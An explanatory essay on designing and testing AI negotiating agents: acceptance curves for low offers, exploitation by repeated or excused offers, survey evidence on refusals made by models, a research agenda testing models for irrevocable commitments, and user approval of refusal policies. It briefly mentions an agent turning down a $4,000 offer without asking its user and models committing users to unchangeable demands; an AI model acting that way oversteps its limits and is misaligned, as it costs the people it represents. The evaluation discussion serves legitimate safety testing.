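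### Constrained offers, repeated offers and excessive demands

An agent that passes the basic test may still do badly once the proposer can make excuses, try again or make demands of his own.

The designer can test how the agent responds to excuses by telling it that the proposer cannot offer more than $2, once with proof and once on the proposer's word alone. With proof, the agent should normally accept. Without proof, it should accept at most 62.5% of the time, as with any other $2 offer. If the excuse alone raises acceptance to 90%, a proposer who could have offered $5 earns $7.20 on average by lying, compared with $5 from an even split.

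A proposer may start at $2 and add a dollar after each refusal. If the agent in the example makes a new random choice each time, this proposer keeps about $7.21 on average. Reducing the agent's acceptance rate for $4 to 83% barely helps, since the proposer still keeps an average of $7.19. The designer therefore has to test whole negotiations as well as single offers, using a proposer who looks for the most profitable sequence of offers.

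If an automated negotiator keeps no record of earlier conversations, a proposer can open a new one after each refusal and make the same offer again. A person would notice the same buyer repeating a bid. An agent that accepts $2 in 40% of conversations will accept it at least once in five conversations 92% of the time. To prevent this, the agent needs to make one random choice for each deal and stick to it, which requires some way of recognizing the deal when it comes up again.

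**Excessive demands.** The designer can also test the agent as the proposer, with responders who demand $6, $7, $8 and $9. For each demand, the responder's average payoff should stay at or below the $5 that the agent considers fair. An agent that gives in to a $9 demand 70% of the time fails, because the responder earns at least $6.30 on average. The designer should also check what the agent offers when it doesn't give in, since a fallback of $5 can make bluffing profitable.

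The designer should also check how the agent's own demands change when a user tells it to get as much money as possible. The agent might start refusing $5. It could also become too willing to accept, because a model that judges each refusal in isolation would take every offer on the grounds that $1 is better than nothing.

### Whether people accept a refusal made by a model

People seem fairly comfortable with a model refusing an offer on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked a representative sample of 1,505 people in the United States in October 2025 how socially appropriate it was to refuse each possible split of a sum of 10. In one version a person refused another person's offer, and in the other a language model refused it for someone. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the answer most others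 gave, so the study measured what people thought the general opinion was.

Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to disapprove more when a model refused than when a person did, because they thought people see machines as tools that shouldn't punish anyone. They found no significant difference overall. For offers of 0, 1 and 2, participants rated the model's refusal about a tenth of a point lower on a scale from −1 to 1, but these differences weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study can't rule out slight disapproval of models that refuse very low offers.

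Another limitation is that the participants judged the refusals as onlookers. None of them had just lost money because of an agent, and the opinion of people who have matters most to a designer. Someone whose agent turned down $4,000 without asking might be less understanding.

An agent that makes offers as well as answering them may meet more resistance than a person would. In September 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate ways of dividing £10 that the recipient couldn't refuse. They rated eight of the 11 divisions less appropriate when an AI model had chosen them on someone's behalf than when the person had, and even the equal split lost some approval. In two 2025 experiments that the paper cites, people were also readier to refuse low offers from an AI than from a person. Designers shouldn't assume that people will accept an offer from an agent as readily as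 they would from a human.

### Testing for commitments that block a later compromise

An agent could have a sound acceptance curve and still commit its user to an irrevocable demand. If the other side also makes one, safe Pareto improvements can limit the damage, but only if the agents haven't ruled them out. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how it wants to test current models for behavior and reasoning that would rule out these improvements.

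Some of the tests check whether a model makes or recommends an irreversible commitment that leaves no room for a safe Pareto improvement, or fails to suggest such an improvement when it would clearly help. Under the agenda, the first is a failure even when the user specifically asked for the commitment. For example, a user might ask the model to send out another agent with unchangeable orders to demand 60% of a disputed sum. The model would fail if it simply wrote the orders. It would do better to point out that the other side might be doing the same, and to suggest a fallback in case the demands clash.

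Other tests check how a model reasons. A model may misidentify safe Pareto improvements even after reading a definition, or reject one because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. It may treat a question that experts still dispute as settled, or commit itself in an important negotiation without looking for alternatives, although it has the time and tools to do so. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have found that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

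The group plans to start with ordinary chat conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and later to more elaborate simulated conflicts. It also wants to test whether simple remedies help, such as giving the model a good explanation of safe Pareto improvements before it negotiates.

Judging the answers will be harder than checking an acceptance curve, because a model can have good reasons to reject a particular arrangement. The agenda therefore focuses on unambiguous mistakes. DiGiovanni (2026) gives his rough view of what should count as an unambiguous mistake in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, which also includes a workflow for people who want to help run the tests.

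The agenda concedes that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones. A careless remedy could also do harm, for instance by teaching models to put off commitments that would have allowed a safe Pareto improvement. Someone building an ordinary purchasing agent can take a few minutes to ask it for an irrevocable final demand and see whether it warns the user first.

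### Who fixes the fair share

Someone has to choose the figure for the user's fair share, which the test depends on. The user has a strong claim to choose it, because the user loses the money when the agent refuses an offer. But a user who can enter any number may enter $9, and two agents with instructions like that will never make a deal. The developer might choose a more moderate number, but if customers complain more about failed deals than about mediocre ones, it can reduce complaints by setting every user's fair share a little too low.

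In one sensible arrangement, the developer supplies a rule, such as an even split of the gain, and the user supplies the facts that only the user knows. In the used-car example, the seller would tell her agent what the car is worth to her ($5,000) and whether a dealer has made an offer. She could also choose a lower fair share if she badly needed the sale.

The agent would still have to estimate what the car is worth to the buyer, and a wrong estimate can lose the seller money. The buyer would actually pay up to $8,000, so an even split means a price of $6,500. If the agent thinks he would pay $9,000, it treats $7,000 as fair and refuses $6,500 at least one time in five. This $1,000 overestimate costs the seller about $300 on average. An agent that is unsure of the buyer's value should refuse small shortfalls less often than the formula suggests, although this gives buyers some reason to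 understate what they would pay.

### Whether to disclose the policy

Disclosing the refusal policy raises the share of proposers who know about it and respond to it. When thousands of people use the same agent, their position is more like a union's than a single worker's, because proposers can learn the agent's habits from other people's deals, and a refusal for one user may improve the next user's offer.

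The designer should run the tests before disclosing anything. In the invented example, many proposers might offer $5 because it seems fair. If they read that the agent accepts $4 in 95% of cases, they have a reason to offer $4 instead, which would lower the user's average from $5 to $3.80.

The designer can publish the refusal rule and the test results while keeping the user's circumstances private. This matters because a buyer who learns that the seller has no other offers may become more confident that she will give in. An outside auditor could confirm that the agent follows the published rule, so that proposers don't have to take the developer's word for it. The published rule doesn't have to be permanent, and the designer can leave room for a fallback if two agents' demands clash.

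### When to ask the user

A safeguard that asks the user to approve each refusal can undo the policy. By the time the agent asks, the proposer has already made the low offer, and the user is choosing between $4 and nothing. Suppose the agent would refuse $4 one time in six, and the user overrules half of those refusals. The overall acceptance rate rises from 83% to about 92%, and the proposer averages $5.50 by offering $4. A proposer who knows that the user can overrule refusals has good reason to make that offer.

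Users won't always overrule the agent's refusals. In the Milan experiment, people who decided after seeing a greedy offer refused it more often than people who decided in advance. If the agent also asks users about offers it would accept, an annoyed user might turn some of them down. Whether users overrule refusals or add their own, the acceptance curve from the test no longer describes what proposers will face.

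It is better for the agent to get the user's approval for the whole policy before an offer arrives. It can show the user the fair share, the chance of refusing each offer and the most that a single refusal could cost. Refusing $4 out of $10 one time in six costs the user about 67 cents on average, which few people would worry about. With $1 million at stake, the same policy would cost about $67,000 on average when the offer is 40%, and a single refusal would cost $400,000. Many users would want a gentler policy for a deal that large, and choosing it in advance avoids weakening the agent's position during the negotiation.

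Some offers should still go to the user. The proposer may have evidence that he can't pay more, the offer may contain an obvious mistake, such as the wrong currency, or the user's situation may have changed since they approved the policy. The designer should write these exceptions down in advance and require evidence for them where possible. Otherwise a proposer will soon learn which excuse gets a low offer past the agent to the user, who would rather take $4 than nothing.
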